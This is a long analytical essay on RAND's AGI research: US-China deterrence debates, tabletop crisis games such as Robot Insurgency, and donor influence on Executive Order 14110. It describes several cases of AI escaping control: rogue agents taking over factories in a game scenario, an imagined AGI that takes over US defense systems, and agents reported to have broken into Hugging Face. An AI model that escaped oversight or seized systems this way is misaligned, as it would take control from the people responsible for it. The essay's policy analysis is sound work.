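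Mazarr was responding to a much more aggressive proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggested a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's project that threatened to give it a monopoly on superintelligence. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either could know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, or agree on when to attack. He proposes that both countries prepare their societies for a series of smaller dangers and promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

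Dan Hendrycks, the first of the three, runs the Center for AI Safety, so a safety researcher helped write the more warlike plan, while an analyst from a defense research center argued for restraint. Security language can evidently enter the debate before an intermediary gets involved.

### Reasons to cooperate with China

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) considers what each government would want in response to each of the five problems. It finds likely incentives for conflict only with wonder weapons, where it also finds reasons to compete and to cooperate. Systemic shifts and instability give both countries reasons to compete and to cooperate. For nonexperts with dangerous weapons and for artificial entities, the paper lists only cooperation, because neither country can manage those risks alone. It proposes building on the two governments'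 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The last two entries seem too hopeful. Two countries can both want to avoid a rogue AI while each prefers that the other take the precautions. A December 2025 RAND newsletter describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

Suppose that the country that gets ahead gains 10 and the other loses 10, and that any country that races also loses 4 from the risk of accidents (these numbers are invented). If its rival holds back, a country gains 6 by racing and nothing by holding back. If its rival races, it loses 4 by racing and 10 by holding back. Each country therefore races and loses 4, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

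Now suppose that getting ahead is worth only 3. If the rival holds back, a country loses 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. If the rival races, the country loses 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Each country now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Persuading leaders that being first brings a smaller advantage could therefore do more for cooperation than a general appeal to shared interests. This is a good reason to take the Rideout argument seriously, even if its practical measures are modest.

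Actual talks between the US and China may fall far short of securing restraint on both sides. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* casts doubt on whether the next phase of discussions can even define red lines for dangerous uses of AI. It expresses hope for regular contact between technical experts in the two governments.

### When an issue becomes a security issue

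In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave political scientists a way to study this kind of language. In what they call securitization, a speaker claims that something valuable, usually a state, faces a threat to its existence, and asks an audience to accept measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can debate them openly.

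By this definition, Mitre's testimony is a mild case. He described grave threats, but he asked agencies for things they can do under ordinary rules, such as learning about the technology, letting cyber operators experiment with it and writing contingency plans. MAIM fits the definition much better, since it would make sabotage an accepted response to another country's research. RAND's crisis games fall in between. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes players facing an acute national crisis in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor, but their decisions have no real consequences.

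Safety researchers who warn about extinction usually want to protect humanity. RAND's AGI initiative focuses on what the US government should do, and most of the problems that RAND's Jim Mitre lists concern American power. The two aims overlap a lot, but if the United States won the race to AGI and the winning system then escaped control, the victory would satisfy only the aim of American power.

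Security language has most clearly brought the subject attention, including a Senate hearing, newspaper coverage and a briefing for military planners. It may also bring authority, because defense and intelligence agencies can order people to collect information and prepare for emergencies. It could plausibly bring larger budgets too, since Mitre asked for AI with enough computing power and suitable networks for experiments. But Mitre named no sum, and money for those experiments would not necessarily pay for alignment research.

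Scientists who want officials to act also have a good practical reason to use security language, because officials already know it. Mitre told RAND's interviewer that technologists who raise the alarm are "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security specialists don't know where the technology is going. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall says the cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington has left legislators unprepared and is now more dangerous than any foreign adversary. Bengio chose to publish his paper *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* in a national security collection from the Aspen Strategy Group.

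### Secrecy

RAND publishes these papers openly, but some of its analysts recommend hiding AI facilities. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of America's AI infrastructure so that a first strike can't destroy it. Mueller also includes hidden AGI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack.

This advice conflicts with other arguments in RAND's own collection. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries don't know what their rivals can do, and concealment could prolong it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is already poorly suited to ordinary arms control, because inspectors would have to examine military and commercial secrets.

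A supporter of concealment could point to missile submarines, which made deterrence more stable because an enemy couldn't find them. Each superpower still had a rough idea of how many the other had. An AI equivalent would hide where important systems run but disclose enough about their abilities to prevent panic. Mazarr supports some openness, since he also wants the United States to be open about its policy toward rival projects. But knowing that a rival doesn't plan to attack is less reassuring if nobody knows what its AI can do.

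### Rivalry

RAND presents AGI as more than a race. Its five problems include instability, Frelinger and Mueller argue against an all-out race, and the 2025 paper on China explores ways to cooperate. But competition is still the background to almost all of this work, and some of the arguments for caution present caution as a way to compete.

Jackson (2026) does this openly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, judging countries by their gains from AI minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If a reckless country gains 100 but loses 50, and a careful one gains 80 but loses 10 (again with invented numbers), the careful one is ahead by 70 to 50. An official who cares only about beating China therefore has a reason to fund safety. But that reason disappears if most of the harm falls on other countries, and the calculation is of little use for a disaster that would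 end the competition.

The larger risk is that officials remember the rivalry but not the warnings about it. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. I found no sign that he got this from RAND. His reasoning resembles Mitre's argument against a moratorium, but it doesn't include Mitre's accompanying argument against a crash program.

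Governments can also wrongly believe they are in a race. *Are you really in a race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that fear of a German atomic bomb drove many Manhattan Project scientists, although Germany had no serious program to build one. Rivalry could also help an AI system escape control. Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* imagines an American AGI in 2030 that asks for access to every US defense system, saying that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and then takes over those systems.

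People who favor security language can reply that the United States and China would be rivals regardless of what RAND wrote, and that a plan that ignores the rivalry won't persuade either government. Beall's program combines export controls and military use of AI with diplomacy toward China. Their argument is a reasonable defense of mentioning the rivalry, but it doesn't justify assuming that every safety measure must also help one side win.

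### Harms without an enemy

Four of Mitre's five problems involve hostile people or competing countries. The fifth concerns artificial entities instead, but even there he describes AGI as an actor on the global stage, which makes it sound a little like a hostile state. That description fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fairly well.

RAND's wording doesn't describe slower harms well. For example, people might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. The phrase "systemic shifts in power" could have covered this, but Mitre's testimony applied it to power between countries. The testimony also gave no example of an American company or agency using AGI to gain power at home, which would be an awkward subject for an adviser to the US government.

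RAND's other papers mention some of these harms, often briefly. The editors of the 2025 collection acknowledge in a footnote that AGI may profoundly affect economies and institutions without leading to war. Mazarr includes alignment and control in his strategy, but only at the end of a list that begins with protecting critical infrastructure. Mueller said on the podcast that AI raised other concerns besides the geopolitical ones he and Frelinger had studied.

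*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing subject a central place. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with AI systems in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough security between competing countries to make this possible. In this argument, security is partly a means of keeping that control, which people could lose without any enemy taking it from them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai approvingly described the argument as going beyond technical alignment, and saw in it a limited basis for cooperation between the United States and China.

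Security agencies already have people who work on relations between competing countries, but it is much less clear which office would notice humans gradually losing control of their own decisions, or what that office could do about it.

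## What do AGI crisis games show, and how far can their results be trusted?

RAND also uses games to find out which officials would act in an AI crisis and what they would lack. In a tabletop game, players take official roles and discuss their responses to a written crisis scenario. A player acting as Secretary of State has to recommend something to the President before the session ends, whereas an official who reads a paper about rogue AI can put off forming an opinion.

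Defense planners have long used games. RAND built one for the Pentagon to support the 2018 National Defense Strategy and later adapted it into a board game called Hedgemony. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong explains that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads players to new insights. This modest aim suits AGI because there are no past AGI crises to study.

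### From nuclear weapons to AGI

RAND's format for these crisis games is called "The Day After". In *"The Day After..." Study*, done for the Air Force, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) used it to explore what would happen if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. More than 200 people from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and Washington research organizations took part in four series of exercises. The scenarios were a breakdown of control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on South Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia.

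The players mostly opposed intervention in the Soviet and South Asian nuclear crises, where they saw no vital American interest immediately at risk. In the other two crises, the dominant view favored fighting, preferably with conventional weapons. Millot and colleagues drew lessons for the Air Force from these discussions, including that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions ahead. That may well be right, but it is the analysts' inference, and it favors the Air Force, which was their client.

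In 1995, the Pentagon asked for a version about cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a crisis set around 2000, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while computer and communications systems fail in the United States. RAND ran the game six times in five months. The players were senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). They widely agreed that someone in the White House needed to take charge of the federal response, but they disagreed about how serious the threat was.

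RAND's AGI center now uses the same format on a platform called Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They doubt that the government can make most of its AGI policy in advance, because the effects of AGI could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect the government to make policy in response to particular incidents instead, so they want officials to have plans ready. Donors and RAND itself pay for these games, whereas the Air Force and the Pentagon commissioned the earlier ones.

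### Two hours with a rogue AI

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. An Infinite Potential game takes ten to 16 people and needs no preparation. In Robot Insurgency, the players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Players speak for their departments but don't have to imitate any real official. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players should assume the rest of the world is much as it is now.

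In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a huge cyberattack against self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players can question the expert before the facilitator asks what they want to do.

All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players might want China to join a broad coalition against them. If it was an AI system acting alone, players would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading. Players couldn't settle the question, so they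 looked for steps that would make sense in any case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

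Every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All the groups wanted to cooperate with China and other countries, but players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed for that. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

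At the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first decisions. Someone who recommended preparing for war with China, for example, has to consider how that would have affected the chances of getting China's help. In some sessions, players also consider what the government could have done before the crisis. Two groups considered building shutdown switches into robots and other connected products, and raised concerns about security, civil rights and whether so many companies would cooperate.

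A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts use the notes to identify the judgments players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted, among other things, a way to shut down selected machines, a team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI before it becomes an emergency.

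The game preserves safety researchers' concern about loss of control better than most papers written for security officials, because players have to treat it as a fact for half the session. They hear much less about how the agents got loose, and nearly all the capabilities on the list are for responding to an escape instead of preventing one. In every group, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack, because they expected to need it for defense. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, also recommends that developers and governments build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start, measures that a committee meeting after the escape has little reason to consider.

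### What the published games found

RAND has published at least seven reports on the games since October 2025. One of the most revealing results comes from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In its scenario, players first learn that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

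Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's down. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Since they all faced the same crisis, much of the difference probably came from beliefs they already held. RAND could therefore have got quite different advice for the President by inviting different people.

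Players agreed more on the biological threat in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, but they gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning of biological threats. That recommendation doesn't depend much on the scenario, since early warning would also help against a natural outbreak.

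RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes games in which China runs an online campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI's effects on jobs and safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. They believed that hostile messages succeed because the audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. RAND says they "found" this, but the games had no such audience to test it on. The scenario could also make officials quicker to suspect China when Americans protest against an AI company, although RAND's recommendations include retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from the companies.

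Unemployment is the main worry in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, November 2026). In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. Two RAND reports add other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on five, including Remote Control and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers what Europe would need to prepare.

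| Report | Games | When |
|---|---:|---|
| Predd and colleagues on Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 |
| Smith and colleagues on Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Shenk and colleagues on Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 players | Published April 2026 |
| RAND on Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| RAND on loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| RAND on European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
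| Sytsma and colleagues on economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |

Adding up the games across reports would probably count some of them twice, because the reports on loss of control and on the economy both use a scenario called Business and Civil Society and their dates overlap. In an essay about the platform's first year, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 games and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that comes to 13 or 14 players per game.

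### Games in which the other side moves

RAND writes both turns of a Day After game in advance, so even if the players shut down every factory in the first turn, the AI agents still take over factories in the second. The format can show what players want to do, but not whether it would work. Nobody plays the rogue AI or the Chinese government, so the players never face an opponent who adapts to their decisions.

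Some other games let the two sides respond to each other. In Intelligence Rising, run by the British charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, players represent governments and AI developers in a race for advanced AI. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players saw a consequence of their decision, which they would not have in a Day After game. But that consequence was based on the moderator's view of how China would behave, so the session is weak evidence about what export controls would do.

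The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, goes further in its own exercises by having someone play the AI systems. This gives the AI a strategy, but only one that a human can think of.

RAND also has games of this more interactive kind. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), Tsunami explores how national leaders would handle the arrival of AGI while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Breakwater, the game in RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), is closer to the dispute over sabotage and deterrence. It examines when the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect that decision. RAND describes the results as "initial observations and hypotheses", which is about as much as early plays of a new game can support.

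Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full-day exercise in the spring of 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* records that people from government, academia and business took part. RAND's own game lasts only two hours, partly because RAND has to attract busy officials to a game that their agencies didn't order.

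### What the script decides in advance

Officials cannot learn how likely a rogue AI attack is by running more games. RAND wrote the agents' escape into Robot Insurgency, so it would happen in every run. Smith and colleagues chose the scenario because people often describe the possible harm as very large, although it is unclear how a loss of control would happen. That is a good reason to prepare for it, but not evidence of how likely it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 make the premise less speculative than it was when RAND wrote it, but the break-in does not show how likely agents are to seize factories around the world.

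The designers would agree with most of this. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". He also calls the games "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI, which is fair if the subject is how people talk in a crisis meeting. RAND's headlines sometimes go further. According to the summary of the November report, disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". Players may well believe that, but they did not test every tool, and the scenario set the speed of the disruption in advance.

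Robot Insurgency has a similar problem. Many players thought the government could not respond effectively to the rogue agents, largely because the agents had already spread so far, but RAND had written that spread into the second turn. Officials can learn more from the disagreement over China, because the script left that choice to the players, who explained how it depended on who was to blame.

Designers can also put solutions into a game. The 1995 cyber exercises led to a recommendation that the government study a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the systems and rules that would keep the country running through a cyberattack. Players found the idea very attractive, but it came from Molander and colleagues, who had introduced it in the exercise.

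Shutdowns may be another example. In 1995 the players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defense, and some doubted it was even possible in a crisis. In 2025 all four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control. Changes in technology or differences between the attacks could explain this. But in RAND's summary of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems in the first turn, so the players did not have to come up with the idea.

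### Who is in the room

The four Robot Insurgency games had 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held senior posts as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had 12 players, of whom only one was a current or former official and nine were junior analysts. When RAND reports that "participants in all exercises" wanted something, it gives these two groups equal weight, even though most people in the second had never held government jobs like these.

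RAND first invited people from offices that deal with AI, then people from national security agencies, and asked its own experts and those already invited for more names. It also approached policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. These people are more likely than most officials to find an AI crisis plausible and to accept an invitation to a game about one. Smith and colleagues say they wanted a wide range of experience so that they would hear about more issues, and were not trying to measure the average opinion in Washington.

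Many short games can be more useful for finding gaps than one elaborate game. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 30 percent chance of noticing an important gap. The chance that at least one of four groups notices it is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent. With ten groups, it is 97 percent. This calculation assumes that the groups are independent, but people who work on the same problems and recommend one another may all overlook the same gap.

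Players can also assume that something doesn't exist because they don't know about it. The Robot Insurgency groups wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but had to use the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Homeland Security isn't among the departments from which Smith and colleagues say they invited current officials. Someone from that department might have known of a better list, or confirmed that there wasn't one. In the Societal Warfare games, players worried that state and local officials would have to respond without clear communication from Washington. RAND mentions former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers among the players, but no state or local officials.

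A gap that comes up in a game is therefore worth checking with the agency responsible. If a player asks who has the authority to disconnect a private data center and nobody in the room knows, RAND has learned only that the players were unsure. A government lawyer can look up the answer. It may be that no official has that authority, in which case the game will have helped identify a real problem at little expense.

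### Testing the games themselves

The 1995 exercises offer some evidence that playing changes people's minds. Molander and colleagues observed that players almost always came to see the cyber threat as more serious as they played. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), a shorter account by Molander, Riddile and Wilson, also describes players' concern rising as they learned more about the subject and debated it. All three writers had gone through the same change.

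They took this as a sign that the problem was hard. That could be right, since people who study a real danger often become more worried about it. But a vivid story and worried colleagues could also make players more worried about a danger that never arrives. The exercises had no comparison group that spent the same time reading a briefing or discussing another threat, so it is impossible to tell whether players' views changed because they learned something or because they were immersed in the scenario. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues relied on notes of the discussions and report no survey of players' opinions before and after.

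Research on wargames suggests better tests are possible. CNA, which runs an FFRDC for the Navy, has argued that a single large wargame is a poor way to test a hypothesis because it costs too much to repeat. It recommends reducing a problem to its essentials in small games, so researchers can run them many times and analyze the results statistically. Infinite Potential games are already short and repeatable, but they are harder to analyze because their results are conversations and RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs.

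RAND has used comparisons in other games. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) included a baseline game to compare with play that had AI on the battlefield. Even with a good comparison, a game is only one method among several. The National Academies' *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014) warned the Air Force to treat any analytic method as an aid to research and decisions, not as a product it can buy to get answers.

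Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or with better-protected infrastructure. RAND could make this a proper experiment by assigning players at random to the old and new versions and keeping everything else the same. It could then test whether faster attribution makes a group less likely to prepare for war with China. It could also ask players for their views before the game, at the end and six months later, and put the same questions to officials who had only read a briefing. The results wouldn't show how likely a rogue AI is, but they would give an agency a reason to fund attribution first, or to fund something else.

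## Did safety philanthropy gain undue influence over federal policy through RAND?

Donors pay for RAND's crisis games and for much of its other research on frontier AI. One donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted federal officials to give more attention to catastrophic risks from AI. RAND had helped the White House draft Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Critics argued that a foundation with ties to AI companies was shaping federal policy through a research center that officials trusted to be neutral.

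RAND probably influenced the order. There is little sign that donors dictated its advice, but RAND should have been more open about its role.

### What Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy began supporting RAND's work on technology policy in April 2023, ten months after Matheny left the White House (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). A larger gift followed in October (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Good Ventures lists two of the 2024 gifts in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

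| Date | Amount | Use | Recorded by |
|---|---:|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training program and research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, the graduate school and a China center | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training program and research fund | Good Ventures |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | "Emerging Technology Initiatives" | Open Philanthropy |
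| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Total | $32 million | | |

The date of the $5 million gift is inferred from a later entry in which Open Philanthropy refers to support in July 2024. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work, bringing the total to $46 million.

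These are small sums for RAND. The $32 million, spread over 26 months, comes to about $15 million a year, or roughly 3 percent of RAND's $469.7 million revenue for fiscal year 2025. With the biosecurity gift, the share is still below 5 percent. But clients decide how RAND spends most of its revenue, while Matheny could spend the gifts at his own discretion, so they could pay for a large part of a new research program.

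Open Philanthropy had less control over the money because it let Matheny decide how to spend it, rather than funding a particular study. But it had chosen Matheny, and said his earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. A donor who already knows what a recipient cares about has little need to give instructions. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended most of the gifts, and in 2023 he also sat on Anthropic's board.

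RAND has since found other money for work on AI risk. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of donors called the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, RAND's joint initiative with METR. About $17 million of it was for METR, so RAND presumably got most of the remaining $21 million.

### The charge against RAND

Politico made an early version of the charge in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI research at RAND, CSET and other policy centers. It also paid the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Critics told Politico that the focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. They also feared that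 the government would license advanced AI in a way that protected the leading companies.

In December Politico reported on RAND's role in the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew on that report in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had found that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which covers safety and security.

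Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson had later played down the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. He claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress. He pointed out that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, and that Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The $16 million matches the combined April and October gifts in the table.

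Some of Cruz's other claims were wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It did have close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

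Cruz also told Matheny "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that he left to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. He had joined in September 2023, however, so he was a trustee when Biden signed the order, which was the overlap that worried Cruz.

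Much of the letter is about censorship. Cruz accused RAND of helping the Biden administration suppress speech on social media, and cited Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. The government paid for that work, so the contracts might support a complaint that RAND was too close to the administration, but they are not evidence of donor influence.

### The testimony and the order

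The RAND official was Jeff Alstott, who had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. He made his six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, almost six weeks before Biden signed the order (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

| Alstott's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who is using them for huge computations | Owners had to report large clusters, and the Commerce Department had to propose checks on foreign customers |
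| Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must guard against theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold had to report how they protected their weights, with no minimum level of protection |
| Independent assessors review these models before training, during training and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers had to report the results of their own safety tests, and no agency gained the power to stop a release |
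| Companies and government can share safety problems under a safe harbor, which protects those who come forward | No general safe harbor |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, must check their customers | Agencies had to create a screening framework that covered customers, and tie federal research money to its use |
| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covered dangerous sequences, but the order set no length |

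Cruz was right that the subjects overlap heavily, but "all six" is an exaggeration. The order omitted the safe harbor and the most demanding part of the third recommendation, an outside reviewer who could stop a dangerous model. Where the two match, Alstott usually wanted to require action, while the order only required reporting. This may be because a president can use only the powers he already has, while Alstott was speaking to legislators, who could write new law.

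The best evidence that RAND influenced the text is the number 10<sup>26</sup>. Broad ideas such as "report large clusters" were common in 2023, but the same threshold is less likely to appear in two documents independently. But the match doesn't show who thought of the number first. If RAND was already exchanging drafts with the White House in September, Alstott could as easily have got the number from officials as given it to them.

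The order also included an idea that Alstott hadn't spelled out for the senators, safety researchers' worry about loss of control. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the serious dangers it could create, and one of its examples is a model that evades human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The idea may have come from RAND's drafts, other advisers or the White House's own staff.

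President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

### Was anything hidden?

Research centers exist partly to influence policy, so RAND's influence on it was not improper in itself. That influence would be undue if RAND or its donors concealed it, if it kept officials from hearing other advice, if money altered RAND's findings, or if the donors were seeking private gain.

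Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed how much it gave and that Matheny could choose how to spend the money.

RAND was less open about its advice. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, another group of philanthropies. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico this was because the proposal wasn't final.

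That is a weak excuse. The document had already gone to 40 congressional staff members and could influence them, so it was ready for criticism from people who disagreed with it. Labeling it as something other than a RAND report was more honest, since RAND's reports go through review, but staff members could still see that the proposal came from someone at RAND.

In his September testimony, Alstott introduced RAND by citing its 75 years of research and its four FFRDCs. He didn't mention Open Philanthropy. A footnote described RAND's policy of disclosing who pays for its published research, but it also specified that testimony is not a research publication. Senators could easily have assumed that RAND's usual government clients were behind its work on AI.

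Once Biden had signed the order, RAND could have published the text it had given the White House. Officials need some confidential advice so that they can consider bad ideas without seeing them in a newspaper, but that only justified keeping the drafts private until the order was signed. Cruz's first request, for a detailed account of RAND's role, was fair, whatever his other motives.

### Did money change RAND's findings?

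Hiday said RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes" and that more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI risks. The timing partly supports him. Alstott had written his licensing proposal and taken it around Congress by April 19, 2023, so the gift that arrived that month is unlikely to have changed his mind. Politico called Alstott a well-known effective altruist, and both he and Matheny had worked on technology and security in government before any of these gifts.

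This suggests that Open Philanthropy supported people who already agreed with it, which RAND's guidelines do nothing to prevent.

RAND also published a result that didn't help the case for urgent action. In September 2023 Alstott told the senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Four months later, RAND released a red-team study in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with help from a language model and some without. RAND reported no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were.

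Alstott's statement and the study can both be true, because a model can assist an attacker without improving on the plan the attacker could have made from other sources. But a frightened senator would probably not have made that distinction, and would have benefited from hearing about the study first.

The models may have helped too little for the study to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six teams used a model and six did not, that judges scored the plans from 1 to 9, and that scores within each group typically varied by about 1.5 points. The group averages would have to differ by nearly two points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a model that raised scores by one point would probably go unnoticed. The study also covered only the models available at the time, so it doesn't show what later ones could do.

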